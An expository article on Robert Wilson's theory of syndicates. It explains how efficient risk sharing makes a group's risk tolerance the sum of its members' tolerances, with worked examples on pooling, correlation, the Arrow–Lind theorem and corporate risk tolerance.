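# Wilson's theory of syndicates: how sharing risk changes a group's risk tolerance

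## Risk tolerance and the question Wilson asked

The theory of syndicates covers groups whose members choose a gamble together and divide the payoff, such as three oil companies that jointly buy a drilling lease or the partners in an investment fund. The economist Robert Wilson set out the theory in 1968. In this theory, when the members divide the payoff efficiently, the group's risk tolerance is the sum of the members' own. A group that does this can therefore take gambles that each member would turn down alone. The same reasoning underlies an argument that a large charitable fund, pooled from many donors, should pay almost no attention to risk. Whether that follows depends on the exact definitions of "risk tolerance" and "efficiently".

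### One gamble and one person

Suppose a coin toss pays $20,000 on heads and costs $10,000 on tails. Its expected value is the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is half of $20,000 minus half of $10,000, or $5,000. A risk-neutral person values every gamble at its expected value and would pay up to $5,000 for this one. Many people would pay less, and some would refuse the toss even for free, because losing $10,000 would hurt them more than winning $20,000 would help.

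Economists describe this attitude with a utility function, u(w), which assigns a number to every level of wealth w. They assume that a person picks the gamble with the highest expected (average) utility. A risk-averse person's utility function is concave, meaning that utility rises with wealth but each further dollar adds less than the one before. The slope u' is therefore positive, and the second derivative u'', the rate at which the slope changes, is negative.

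Suppose an investor has $100,000 and her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth. After the toss she will have either $120,000 or $90,000. The logarithms of these sums are 11.695 and 11.408, and their average, 11.551, is the logarithm of $103,923. For her the toss is as good as a sure gain of $3,923, which is her certainty equivalent for the gamble. Her risk premium is the $1,077 difference between the expected value and this certainty equivalent, the amount she would give up on average to be rid of the uncertainty.

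### Risk tolerance

The curvature of the utility function determines the size of the premium, but u'' alone is a poor measure of curvature. Multiplying a utility function by seven makes u'' seven times as large but changes none of the choices the function implies. Dividing u' by u'' removes this arbitrary scale. Risk tolerance is the ratio −u'/u'', measured in dollars. Its reciprocal, −u''/u', is absolute risk aversion.

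For small gambles there is a simple link between tolerance and premium:

risk premium ≈ variance ÷ (2 × risk tolerance)

The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of his 1964 paper, set out the ideas behind this formula. When outcomes stay near the average, the bend in the utility curve lowers a person's expected utility by about half the variance times the size of u''. A small sure loss lowers her utility by about the loss times u'. The risk premium is the sure loss that lowers it by the same amount as the bend, which is about half the variance divided by the risk tolerance.

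Both outcomes of the coin toss lie $15,000 from the mean, so the variance is 225 million squared dollars. Under logarithmic utility, risk tolerance equals wealth, here $100,000. The formula gives a premium of $1,125, close to the true $1,077. A half share of the toss has half the expected value but only a quarter of the variance, so its premium is about a quarter as large.

The approximation gets worse as the stakes approach the person's tolerance. The table compares the approximate premium for the coin toss with the exact premiums under logarithmic and exponential utility, at three levels of tolerance. Under exponential utility, tolerance is the same at every level of wealth.

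| Risk tolerance | Approximate premium | Exact, logarithmic | Exact, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $5,625 | $5,000 | $5,165 |
| $100,000 | $1,125 | $1,077 | $1,121 |
| $1,000,000 | $112.50 | $111.95 | $112.50 |

At a tolerance of a million dollars, the premium is about 2% of the expected value, so the investor is close to risk-neutral about this toss. She would be far from risk-neutral about a toss a hundred times as large. As a yardstick, Smith (2004) notes in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* that if a gamble's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) is around a tenth of the risk tolerance, the premium is about half a percent of the tolerance.

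People don't know their own utility functions, so decision analysts estimate risk tolerance by asking questions. Smith reports a test from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, which offers an even chance of winning some amount r or losing half of it. Most people will accept when r is small, but as r grows they reach a point where they are indifferent between accepting and declining. The r at that point is roughly their risk tolerance. Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance* gives a version of this question by Bob Clemen, who uses the answer to estimate the risk tolerance in an exponential utility function.

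The coin toss above has exactly this form, with r at $20,000. Someone who is just indifferent to it has a tolerance of about $20,000, which is why the premium in the first row of the table is very close to the expected value of $5,000. The test is exact for logarithmic utility. For exponential utility, indifference occurs when r is about 96% of the true tolerance, an error much smaller than the imprecision in anyone's answer.

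Risk tolerance also relates to the largest loss a person will accept. According to *Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss*, someone who faces a 1 in 20 chance of total loss, and will tolerate a loss of at most L, has a risk tolerance of L/3. Exponential utility has an upper limit, so a large enough possible loss outweighs any gain. When the chance of loss is 1 in 20, this happens at about three times the risk tolerance (the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996). An investor with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $100,000 would refuse a 1 in 20 chance of losing $300,000 even if it came with a 19 in 20 chance of gaining billions.

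### Absolute and relative risk aversion

Exponential utility has the form u(w) = −e^(−w/T), where T is the tolerance. Because T is constant, wealth does not affect the decision. A person with a T of $100,000 puts the same value on the coin toss whether she has $100,000 or $1 billion, and as a billionaire she would still refuse an even chance of winning $200,000 or losing $100,000. It is hard to believe anyone would behave this way, but analysts still use the function because it makes the algebra easy and because assuming a constant tolerance causes little error over a modest range of wealth.

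Under logarithmic utility, risk tolerance rises in proportion to wealth, so an investor's attitude to proportional gambles stays constant. A gamble with equal chances of adding 20% to her wealth or taking away 10% is worth a sure gain of 3.9% to her, whatever her wealth. Relative risk aversion, a pure number equal to wealth divided by risk tolerance, measures this attitude and determines what fraction of her wealth a person will stake. It is always 1 for logarithmic utility and rises with wealth for exponential utility. The power utilities, a wider family, allow any constant value. At a relative risk aversion of 6, for example, tolerance is one sixth of wealth.

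The two measures can rank two people in opposite orders. A donor with a relative risk aversion of 5 and $50 million has a tolerance of $10 million, a hundred times that of the logarithmic investor with $100,000. She will accept far larger gambles in dollars but stake a smaller share of her wealth.

Real people seem to be more cautious than logarithmic utility implies. Smith collects estimates of relative risk aversion from several studies. Two studies based on investment returns estimated it at 7.8 and 5.27, and the asset allocations recommended in investment newsletters implied values from 2.6 to 24.5, with a mean of 9.33. Barsky and colleagues asked Americans aged 51 to 61 about hypothetical gambles on their income, and estimated a median risk tolerance of 0.14 of wealth. At that ratio, a person with $100,000 has a tolerance of about $14,000 and turns down the coin toss. The tenth percentile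 was 0.04 and the ninetieth 0.53. The exact values deserve little weight, because the survey choices were hypothetical and the newsletters reflect their editors' views as much as their readers'. But people clearly differ a great deal in their risk tolerance, and any group that takes a risk together has to deal with those differences.

### Syndicates and sharing rules

Wilson defined a syndicate as a set of individual decision makers who must make a common decision under uncertainty and who jointly receive a payoff to share. Each member cares about his or her own share, unlike the members of the teams that earlier theorists had studied, who have a single utility function in common.

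A sharing rule is an agreement, made in advance, on what each member will receive for every possible payoff. The members' amounts must add up to the payoff. An equal split is a sharing rule, and so is an arrangement in which one partner takes a fixed fee and the other takes the rest, including any loss.

A sharing rule is efficient (or Pareto efficient) if no other rule would make one member better off without making another worse off. Suppose two partners with exponential utility own the coin toss together. The cautious one has a tolerance of $20,000 and the bold one $100,000. If the cautious partner bears the whole gamble, it is worth about −$165 to him, and his partner gets nothing. If the bold partner instead takes the gamble and pays him $1,000 whichever way the coin falls, he has a certain $1,000 and she has a gamble worth $2,879 to her after the payment. Both gain, so the original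 rule was inefficient. Both can gain more if the cautious partner takes back a small slice of the gamble, because on a small slice the expected gain is larger than the premium.

Efficiency doesn't determine which partner gains more. The partners could just as well have agreed on a side payment of $500 or $2,000. Each amount leads to a different efficient rule, so in practice they have to negotiate.

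### Can the group pass for one person?

Wilson asked when a syndicate behaves as a single decision maker would, even though its members may differ in risk tolerance, in the probabilities they assign to events, or in both. Such a syndicate would have one utility function and one set of probabilities, a surrogate for the whole group, that together yield the choices the group should make. More formally, he asked when efficient group behaviour obeys Leonard Savage's axioms, consistency conditions under which a person's choices amount to maximising expected utility.

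Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, imagine three medium-sized oil companies with a chance to buy a major lease, and ask whether they must settle how to divide the costs and revenues before deciding on the purchase. If a surrogate exists that does not depend on the split, the companies can decide first and negotiate the split later. They can also hand the decision to a manager. Wilson had this practical use in mind when he wrote that such constructions might help in designing company charters and financial instruments, and in delegating decisions to professionals.

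Many groups have no such surrogate. Pratt and Zeckhauser show that a group may sensibly accept a coin toss between two gambles even though it would reject either one alone. They compare it to a couple planning a holiday, where one wants tennis in the Bahamas, the other wants shopping in Paris, and each would rather stay at home than go on the other's trip. The couple would not agree on either trip, but both partners may agree to choose one by coin toss. A single person who maximises expected utility would not do this, because if both trips are worse than staying at home, so is a coin toss between them.

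When the members agree on the probabilities, the trouble disappears if each member's tolerance is a linear function of wealth with the same slope. This condition holds when everyone has exponential utility (the slope is zero) or everyone has logarithmic utility. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that outside this family, the coin-toss anomaly occurs at almost every starting position.

Disagreement about probabilities further restricts which utility functions the members can have. A surrogate that holds for any balance of bargaining power then requires exponential utility. In that case, the group's probabilities are a weighted geometric average of the members' probabilities, with weights proportional to their risk tolerances.

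More groups have a surrogate if one is required only for a particular sharing agreement. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, consider two members with logarithmic utility who disagree about a quantity between 0 and 1. One thinks all values are equally likely, and the other expects high ones. Under one efficient agreement, each member receives the larger share when the quantity takes a value that he or she considers more likely than the other does. The pair then acts like one person with logarithmic utility whose probabilities are the average of theirs. A shift in bargaining power would change the weights in that average, and so change the group's beliefs. If the second member has square-root utility instead, the agreement they examine has no surrogate.

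Wilson concluded that a group whose members hold different beliefs acts as one person if and only if, in each state of the world, every member's share is a straight-line function of the group's payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this theorem in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showing that such linear sharing is enough but not always necessary. It is necessary if the group is to act as one person whatever its members believe.

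### Where the question came from

Wilson built on work about insurance by Borch (1962), who studied companies that trade risks with each other in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*. Borch found that a market where everyone takes the price as fixed will not, in general, reach an efficient division of risk. The companies have to negotiate, which Borch treated as a cooperative game. As Ogaku (2025) explains in *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu*, Borch also showed that every efficient treaty amounts to pooling the companies' risks and then dividing the total. Borch's insurers already had their risks, but Wilson's syndicate also chooses which risk to take, so it needs something like preferences of its own.

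Charles Christenson came closer to that problem in a 1965 book on competitive bidding for corporate securities. Investment banks that bid together for a bond issue must agree on a bid and then split the profit or loss. Wilson described Christenson's system of axioms for these banking syndicates as a special case of his own, apart from some institutional details. Wilson solved one tractable case in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), about a syndicate that pays out dividends over time. In that case the group acts like an individual, and explicit formulae combine the members' risk preferences and probabilities into those of the group. His general treatment, "The Theory of Syndicates", followed within months in *Econometrica* (Volume 36, Issue 1, 1968).

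## Why members' risk tolerances add up and how this fixes their shares

Wilson's result follows from a few lines of calculus when the members agree on the probabilities and each cares only about his or her own share. If the group's payoff is x, member i receives sᵢ(x) and has utility function uᵢ. When all the members are risk-averse, every efficient sharing rule maximises the expected value of the weighted sum λ₁u₁(s₁) + … + λₙuₙ(sₙ) for some set of positive weights λᵢ. A member who negotiated a better deal has a larger weight.

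An expected value is an average over the possible payoffs, so the group can maximise the weighted sum at each payoff separately, whatever the probabilities. The best way to split $50,000, for example, does not depend on how likely the group is to receive it.

At the best split, one more dollar adds the same amount to the sum whoever gets it. Otherwise, moving a dollar from one member to another would raise the sum. Call this common amount μ(x):

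λᵢuᵢ′(sᵢ(x)) = μ(x) for every member i

Pratt and Zeckhauser credit this condition to Borch and Wilson. Since μ(x) is what another dollar is worth to the group, it is the group's marginal utility, and the group's risk tolerance, ρ, is −μ/μ′. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln λᵢ + ln uᵢ′(sᵢ(x)) = ln μ(x)

The next step is to differentiate with respect to x. The weight is a constant, so it disappears:

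sᵢ′(x) × uᵢ″/uᵢ′ = μ′/μ

Now write ρᵢ for member i's risk tolerance at the amount he or she receives. The ratio uᵢ″/uᵢ′ is −1/ρᵢ and the right-hand side is −1/ρ, so sᵢ′(x) = ρᵢ/ρ. The members' amounts add up to x, which means that their shares of an extra dollar add up to one. Summing ρᵢ/ρ over the members therefore gives one, and both parts of the result follow:

ρ = ρ₁ + … + ρₙ

sᵢ′(x) = ρᵢ/(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ)

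An extra $200 lowers a person's marginal utility by about 1% if her risk tolerance is $20,000. If her tolerance is $50,000, the same fall takes about $500. Under an efficient rule, all the members' marginal utilities must fall by the same percentage when the payoff rises, because the weights fix the ratios between them. Members with tolerances of $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000 must therefore take $200, $300 and $500 of an extra $1,000. The group's marginal utility then falls by about 1% for each extra $1,000, as it would for one person with a tolerance of $100,000.

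Under an efficient rule, every marginal share is positive, so all members gain when the group's payoff rises and lose when it falls. Aase (2022), in *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society*, treats this mutuality principle as a main message of the theory. With two members, the share formula implies that each member's share of the risk is the other's absolute risk aversion divided by the sum of their risk aversions. *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing* (2014) uses this ratio as a short-sighted benchmark and adds a correction for dynamic effects.

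### Three partners and one gamble

Suppose three partners have exponential utility and risk tolerances of $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000. They can take a gamble with an even chance of winning $50,000 or losing $25,000. Its expected value is $12,500, but each partner would refuse to take it alone. The table shows each partner's certainty equivalent for the whole gamble, a third of it, and a share proportional to their risk tolerance (20%, 30% and 50%).

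| Partner's tolerance | Whole gamble | One third | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | −$11,602 | $491 | $1,126 |
| $30,000 | −$6,572 | $1,635 | $1,688 |
| $50,000 | −$413 | $2,620 | $2,814 |
| Total for the three together | | $4,746 | $5,628 |

With proportional shares, the gamble is worth $5,628 to the three partners together, exactly what it would be worth to one person with a risk tolerance of $100,000. Splitting it equally reduces that value by $882. All three prefer the proportional split, even the most cautious partner, whose share is two fifths smaller than it would be under an equal split. A third of the gamble is too much risk for him, and the boldest partner is glad to take more of it.

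Shares proportional to risk tolerance do best because they minimize the members' total risk premium. By the last section's approximation, a member with tolerance ρᵢ who takes a fraction k of a gamble with variance V has a premium of about k²V/(2ρᵢ). The fractions must add up to one, and when they are proportional to the tolerances, the total premium is about V divided by twice the sum of the tolerances.

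For exponential utility, the condition for efficiency has an explicit solution:

sᵢ(x) = (ρᵢ/ρ)x + cᵢ

The amounts cᵢ are fixed side payments that add up to zero, and the weights λᵢ affect only these payments. Suppose the most cautious partner found the deal and wants $1,000 for it, $500 from each of the others. The three positions are then worth $2,126, $1,188 and $2,314, and the total is still $5,628. The cautious partner now receives $11,000 after a win and loses $4,000 after a loss. The gap between these outcomes is still $15,000, so he bears the same share of the risk as before. The payment doesn't change any partner's risk tolerance.

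In a 2017 Ohio State University exercise adapted from David Kreps's microeconomics textbook, students solve a three-partner problem of this kind with weights proportional to the partners' tolerances. With exponential utility, these weights make every side payment zero. The students also consider the case where one partner is risk-neutral. His tolerance is then infinite, so he should bear all the risk and the other two should receive fixed sums.

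The partners may also be able to choose how much of a gamble to take. *Foundations of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Abbas, 2015) covers this choice in the same chapter as how a partnership can share an investment and how to establish the partnership's risk tolerance. In the example here, the best portion for a person with exponential utility is her tolerance multiplied by ln 2 and divided by $75,000, the difference between the two outcomes. For the three partners, that is 18.5%, 27.7% and 46.2%. These portions add up to 92.4%, which is also the best portion for one person with a tolerance of $100,000. The partnership would ideally leave 7.6% of the gamble to someone else, but taking all of it lowers its certainty equivalent by only about $35.

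### When the bargain does not affect the decision

Tolerances add up whatever the form of the members' utility functions, as long as the members are risk averse, share efficiently and agree on the probabilities. But a member's tolerance usually depends on how much he or she receives, so the sum can depend on how the members split the money.

Suppose one member's risk tolerance is half of her wealth and another's is a fifth of his, and together they have $1 million. If she has $800,000 of it, the group's tolerance is $440,000. If she has $200,000, the group's tolerance is $260,000. Two groups with the same members and the same total wealth can therefore rank gambles differently because their members agreed to divide the wealth differently.

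How wealth is divided among the members does not affect the group's risk tolerance under the condition from the last section, that all the members' tolerances are linear in wealth with the same slope. Member i's tolerance is then aᵢ + bwᵢ, where wᵢ is the member's wealth and b is the common slope, and the group's tolerance is the sum of the aᵢ plus b times total wealth. Economists call utility functions whose tolerance is linear HARA, for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion, and Howard and Abbas devote a chapter to them under the name of linear risk tolerance.

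A common slope b also makes each member's share a straight-line function of the payoff. When the payoff rises by a dollar, member i receives ρᵢ/ρ of it, so his or her tolerance ρᵢ rises by bρᵢ/ρ, while the group's tolerance ρ rises by b. Both tolerances grow by the same fraction, b/ρ, so their ratio, the member's marginal share, is the same at every payoff.

With straight-line sharing, any member can decide for the whole group. The partner with a tolerance of $20,000 receives a fifth of every gain and loss, so she judges the group's gambles as a person with a tolerance of $100,000 would judge the whole. So do her partners, who have tolerances of $30,000 and $50,000 and shares of 30% and 50%. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that such a group can also divide each of several gambles separately and lose nothing. Other groups should divide the combined total, and may need to split the tenth dollar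 of gain differently from the first.

Outside the exponential case, side payments can change how members share risk. Suppose three partners have logarithmic utility and $1 million between them. A partner who owns $200,000 bears 20% of the risk. If the others pay him $10,000, he becomes more risk tolerant and his efficient share rises to 21%. The group's total risk tolerance is still $1 million, so its choice of gambles does not change.

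Most real partners also have uncertain incomes of their own, which they may not share. If these incomes are independent of the group's gamble, partners with exponential utility can ignore them. For most other utility functions, Pratt and Zeckhauser note, the outside risk changes a member's attitude to new gambles and breaks the linear pattern.

### Groups whose tolerances have different slopes

People's risk tolerances differ widely, even as a fraction of their wealth. If each person's fraction stays constant as they get richer, the slopes of their tolerances differ and the group is outside the HARA family. Pratt (2000), in *Efficient Risk Sharing*, describes nonlinear sharing as typical, with an important exception for groups whose members all have exponential utility, all have logarithmic utility, or all have power utility with the same exponent.

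All other groups can show the coin-toss anomaly from the last section. Pratt and Zeckhauser call it a Horror, because the group "Happily Okays Randomized Risks Over Rejects". Their example is a pair in which one member has logarithmic utility and the other exponential, and a pair like this can also illustrate how large the effect is.

Suppose she has logarithmic utility and $400,000, and he has exponential utility and a tolerance of $100,000. They can take a gamble with an even chance of winning $1,410,000 or losing $364,000, but no division of it is acceptable to both. They would also refuse to pay a $1,000 fee for nothing. Yet both gain if they agree to toss a coin to choose between the gamble and the fee. If the coin selects the gamble, she takes $1,231,000 of a win or bears $281,000 of a loss, and he takes the rest. If it selects the fee, she pays it and also gives him $30,000. Before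 the toss, this agreement is worth about $3,200 to her and $1,500 to him.

The coin toss works because it lets the pair favour her when they gamble and him when they do not. A large win would make her much more tolerant of risk, so he loses less utility by giving her a bigger part of the gamble than by giving her the same benefit in cash. At their starting position, he loses less than half as much.

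The gains are small compared with a gamble whose outcomes differ by almost $1.8 million. Pratt and Zeckhauser say that people's actual preferences, or the procedures that groups use, may make such behaviour rare. They also show that groups still behave sensibly in many ways. A group of risk-averse members is itself risk-averse. If the members become less risk-averse as they get richer, a gamble that is acceptable to the group stays acceptable when any member gains wealth.

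Suppose that having to accept one unattractive gamble would never make a second, independent unattractive gamble attractive to any member. Then the group will refuse a pair of independent gambles if it would refuse each one singly, provided it divides each gamble separately. Pratt and Zeckhauser conjecture that this also holds when the group divides the gambles jointly, and a computer-aided search found no counterexample.

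The sum of tolerances is still useful when no exact group utility function exists. *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty* (Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues, 1986) constructs an approximate one for people with the same beliefs, provided prices do not affect how income is distributed among them. This function's tolerance equals the sum of theirs at prices that lead everyone to choose risk-free consumption. Smith uses shareholders' preferences to bound a company's tolerance without assuming that the company has a utility function.

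### Members who disagree about the probabilities

If the members hold different beliefs, the condition for an efficient split has one more factor, the probability fᵢ(z) that member i assigns to each state of the world z:

λᵢfᵢ(z)uᵢ′(sᵢ(x, z)) = μ(x, z)

Each member's amount now depends on the state z as well as the payoff x, because people who disagree about probabilities can gain by betting with each other. Within any one state, the earlier derivation still holds and the tolerances add up. But for the group to behave like one person, μ must be the product of a marginal utility that depends only on x and a probability that depends only on z. This happens exactly when the sum of the tolerances at a given payoff is the same in every state.

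Ohio State University's *Ralph's heterogeneous partnership* (2017) gives a numerical example with exponential utility. Alice's risk tolerance is 125 and Ralph's is 500. Both think a project's return is normally distributed with a variance of 1,000, but Alice expects 50 and Ralph expects 60. If the payoff they share is the return itself, an efficient agreement gives Alice a fifth of it and Ralph four fifths, in proportion to their tolerances, and adds a bet. Ralph pays Alice one unit for every unit the return falls below 55, and she pays him the same for every unit above 55.

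Both gain from the bet, judged by their own beliefs. Alice's position is worth 12.44 instead of 9.84, and Ralph's is worth 49.76 instead of 47.36. In choosing among projects, the pair acts like one person with a tolerance of 625 who expects this project to return 58. But Alice now receives 55 − 0.8y in total, so she does best when their own project does badly. This isn't a problem in the theory, which assumes that no member can influence the outcome, but real partners would have reason to worry about it.

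In each state, Alice's amount is a straight line in the payoff with a slope of one fifth. Such linear sharing is enough for a group whose members hold different beliefs to act as one person. If the marginal shares are constant within a state, every member's tolerance must rise in proportion to the group's, which requires all the tolerances to have the same slope at the amounts the members receive. A slight change of state at the same payoff only moves money between members. Because the slopes are equal, the tolerances of those who lose money fall by as much as the others' rise, so the group's tolerance, which is the sum, does not change.

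Amershi and Stoeckenius showed, contrary to Wilson, that linear sharing is not always necessary. For example, suppose two members of a group agree with each other about the probabilities and a third does not. Let s be a member's money, measured from some reference level, and let the first member's marginal utility be 1/(e^s − 1) and the second's e^(−s) − 1. If these two have equal weights and receive t between them, the first should get ln(1 + e^t) and the second the remainder, t − ln(1 + e^t).

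Both amounts are curves, but at this split both marginal utilities equal e^(−t), so the pair behaves like one person with exponential utility. A third member with exponential utility can share linearly with the pair, whatever he believes, and the three then act as one person even though two of them have curved shares. Linear sharing is still necessary for the syndicates that Amershi and Stoeckenius call arbitrarily decomposable, which include groups that act as one person whatever their members believe.

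## How group size, correlation and the size of the stakes change the result

A group's risk tolerance grows with its membership, but its risk premium also depends on how much risk it takes. Suppose 100 people each have exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $50,000, so the group's tolerance is $5 million. They can take gambles whose payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, or a variance of 2.5 billion squared dollars. With exponential utility and normal payoffs, the risk premium is exactly the variance divided by twice the risk tolerance, so a member who takes one of these gambles alone has a premium of $25,000.

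### Dividing, pooling and enlarging

The table shows what happens when the group shares four different risks efficiently, which here means equally.

| What the group takes | Standard deviation of the total | Premium for the group | Premium per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gamble | $50,000 | $250 | $2.50 |
| 100 independent gambles | $500,000 | $25,000 | $250 |
| 100 gambles with correlation 0.3 | $2.77 million | $767,500 | $7,675 |
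| One gamble 100 times as large | $5 million | $2.5 million | $25,000 |

When the group divides one gamble, the variance stays the same and the tolerance is 100 times as large, so the premium falls from $25,000 to $250. If each member instead brings an independent gamble to the pool, the variances add, so the total variance and the total tolerance are both 100 times one member's. The group's premium is then $25,000, the same as for one person with one gamble, but 100 people share it.

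Enlarging a gamble is different because the variance rises with the square of the stakes. A gamble 100 times as large has 10,000 times the variance, but the group's tolerance is only 100 times a member's. Each member bears the same risk as he or she would have borne by taking the original gamble alone. The group can still consider a gamble of this size, while the premium for one member alone would be $250 million.

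Suppose each of the original gambles has an expected value of $10,000. Every member would refuse to take one alone. A share in the independent pool is worth $9,750 to each member, and a share in the correlated pool is worth $2,325. Every member would also refuse a share in the enlarged gamble.

The gain from pooling comes from sharing the total risk among more people, not from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent gambles settles near its expected value. One person who took all 100 independent gambles would have a premium of $2.5 million, still $25,000 per gamble. Knispel, Laeven and Svindland (2018), in *Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools*, point out that under exponential utility the certainty equivalent per gamble improves when more people share the total, but not when one person takes more gambles. They also prove, for a wide range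 of utility functions, that the premium per member in a large pool of identical people is close to the usual approximation of the premium for one gamble alone, divided by the number of members.

### Why correlation sets a floor

If every pair of gambles has correlation r, the total variance of n gambles with variance V is nV × [1 + (n − 1)r]. Dividing by twice the group's tolerance, and then by n, gives the premium per member:

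premium per member = (premium alone) × [r + (1 − r)/n]

With a correlation of 0.3, this is $7,500 plus $17,500/n. Each gamble behaves as if it had two parts, one common to all the gambles and one of its own. As the group grows, it can spread the separate parts more thinly. But every member already bears the common part, so nobody is better placed to take it on.

| Members | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.3 |
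|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,500 | $2,725 | $9,250 |
| 100 | $250 | $498 | $7,675 |
| 10,000 | $2.50 | $252 | $7,502 |

Pooling 100 gambles with a correlation of 0.3 helps each member only about as much as pooling three or four independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in most data, doubles the premium in a group of 100 and multiplies it by about 100 in a group of 10,000.

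Doubt about the probabilities can also remain after pooling. Knispel and colleagues consider people who judge a gamble by the worst of several probability models, after allowing for how plausible each model is. As the pool grows, the value of a share approaches the expected payoff under this pessimistic assessment. Pooling removes the members' worry about bad luck but not their worry that the model is wrong, because they all use the same model.

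### Why a rich group is not neutral about its whole wealth

Under logarithmic utility, a person's risk tolerance equals their wealth. If 100 people with this utility and $50,000 each pool their money, their combined wealth and their risk tolerance as a group are both $5 million. The group's relative risk aversion is therefore 1, the same as each member's.

For one member with $50,000, the coin toss that wins $20,000 or loses $10,000 has a premium of $2,085, or 42% of the expected value. For the pool, the premium is about $22, less than half a percent of the expected value. If the pool instead tosses for $2 million against $1 million, the stakes are the same fraction of its wealth as the first toss was of the member's, and the premium rises to about $208,500, again 42% of the expected value.

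The same pattern appears when people choose their own stakes. Someone with logarithmic utility will stake 20% of her wealth on an even-money bet that she has a 60% chance of winning. That is $10,000 for one member and $1 million for the pool. A risk-neutral pool would stake the whole $5 million and accept a 40% chance of losing everything.

This conclusion also holds when members have other levels of relative risk aversion. A group's relative risk aversion is its total wealth divided by the sum of its members' risk tolerances. This is a kind of weighted average of their individual values, so it can't be lower than that of the least risk-averse member. In the earlier example, two people with relative risk aversions of 2 and 5 have $1 million between them. The pair's relative risk aversion is 2.3 if the less risk-averse person has $800,000 of the money and 3.8 if she has $200,000. Adding more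 people like them would raise the group's risk tolerance in dollars, but its relative risk aversion would stay between 2 and 5.

### Public investment and the Arrow–Lind theorem

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind applied the division of a single gamble to government investment. They argued that if the public bears the risk of a project, the total cost of the risk is insignificant and the government should evaluate the project at its expected value. Paul Samuelson and William Vickrey had reached a similar conclusion from the size and diversity of the government's whole portfolio. Arrow and Lind's result did not depend on that portfolio, but they wrote that the "risk-spreading aspect of government investment" is essential to it, in a passage that Gardner (1979) quotes in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*.

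If n taxpayers with risk tolerance T share a project with variance V equally, their total risk premium is V/(2nT), which approaches zero as n grows. If 100 million taxpayers with a tolerance of $50,000 each share a project with a standard deviation of $1 billion, the total premium is $100,000, or a tenth of a cent per person.

This calculation assumes that the project's payoff is independent of the taxpayers' other income. If the two have a covariance of C for a typical taxpayer, a share of the project changes the variance of that person's total income by 2C/n + V/n². The total premium becomes

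C/T + V/(2nT)

and the first term does not shrink as the number of taxpayers grows. Suppose the typical taxpayer's income has a standard deviation of $10,000 and a correlation of only 0.1 with the project. The first term is then $20 million, 200 times the second. It is still only 20 cents per taxpayer, but a government that adds up many such projects will not find the total negligible. A project that pays off mainly in recessions has a negative C, and should get a bonus for its risk instead of a penalty.

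In *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, Baumstark and Gollier state that benefits should be discounted at the risk-free rate if they are independent of the economy's systematic risk and reach a large population. They describe the theorem as very influential in the evaluation of public policy but extremely controversial, because it supports treating public and private investments differently.

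The shares must also be small, which can be hard to arrange. Arrow and Lind assumed that the government receives all of a project's benefits, pays all its costs and distributes the difference. Foldes and Rees, in *A note on the arrow-lind theorem* (1977), object that this assumption rules out any further effect on taxes. An irrigation project, for example, raises farmers' incomes, and the government takes part of the increase in tax. The farmers keep the rest, so a large part of the project's risk falls on a few people whose other income depends on the same harvests.

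### What companies' risk tolerance should be

A large company resembles a government in that many people each own a small part of it. Smith asks how such a company should treat risks that are independent of its shareholders' other risks. He assumes only that the company never acts against its shareholders' unanimous preference, and that its preferences change smoothly from one gamble to a similar one.

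A shareholder with tolerance ρᵢ who owns a fraction sᵢ of the company wants it to act as if its tolerance were ρᵢ/sᵢ. Smith proves that the company's tolerance must lie between the lowest and highest of these targets. In his example, three shareholders have tolerances of $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million. If each owns a third of the company, their targets are $6 million, $10 million and $9 million. He can say only that the company's tolerance should be between $6 million and $10 million.

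If they instead own 24%, 40% and 36% of the shares, in proportion to their tolerances, every target equals the sum of the tolerances, $8.33 million, as it did for the three partners in the last section. Unless all the shareholders have exponential utility, they agree exactly only on small gambles. After trading their shares, the three owners would value an even chance of $5 million or nothing at between $2.146 million and $2.148 million, compared with $1.994 million to $2.202 million when they held equal shares.

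The targets become very large in a large company. Smith imagines a shareholder with a tolerance of $100,000 who has put $10,000 into a company worth $10 billion. She owns one millionth of it, so she would like it to have a tolerance of $100 billion, ten times its value. In general, the ratio of a shareholder's target to the company's value is her tolerance as a fraction of her wealth, divided by the fraction of her wealth invested in the company. Given those two fractions, the ratio doesn't depend on her wealth or the company's size. If her tolerance is a sixth of her wealth, the ratio is 3.3 when she has invested 5% of her wealth and 0.17 when she has invested all of it.

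Smith concludes that a company should have a risk tolerance at least as large as its value if its shareholders are reasonably diversified, with at most 5% of their wealth in it. This is a rough guide, because a cautious shareholder at the tenth percentile of the survey estimates, with a risk tolerance of 4% of wealth and 5% of wealth invested, would want the company's tolerance to be 0.8 times its value.

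Practitioners use much lower figures. Smith reports that Ronald Howard typically found a tolerance of about one sixth of book equity in interviews with top executives, and that McNamee and Celona recommend 20% of market value. For a company worth $10 billion, the 20% rule gives a tolerance of $2 billion. A project with a standard deviation of $500 million has a premium of $62.5 million at that tolerance, compared with $12.5 million if the tolerance equals the company's value. The choice matters little for small projects. For a project with a standard deviation of $5 billion, the premium is over a billion dollars at either tolerance.

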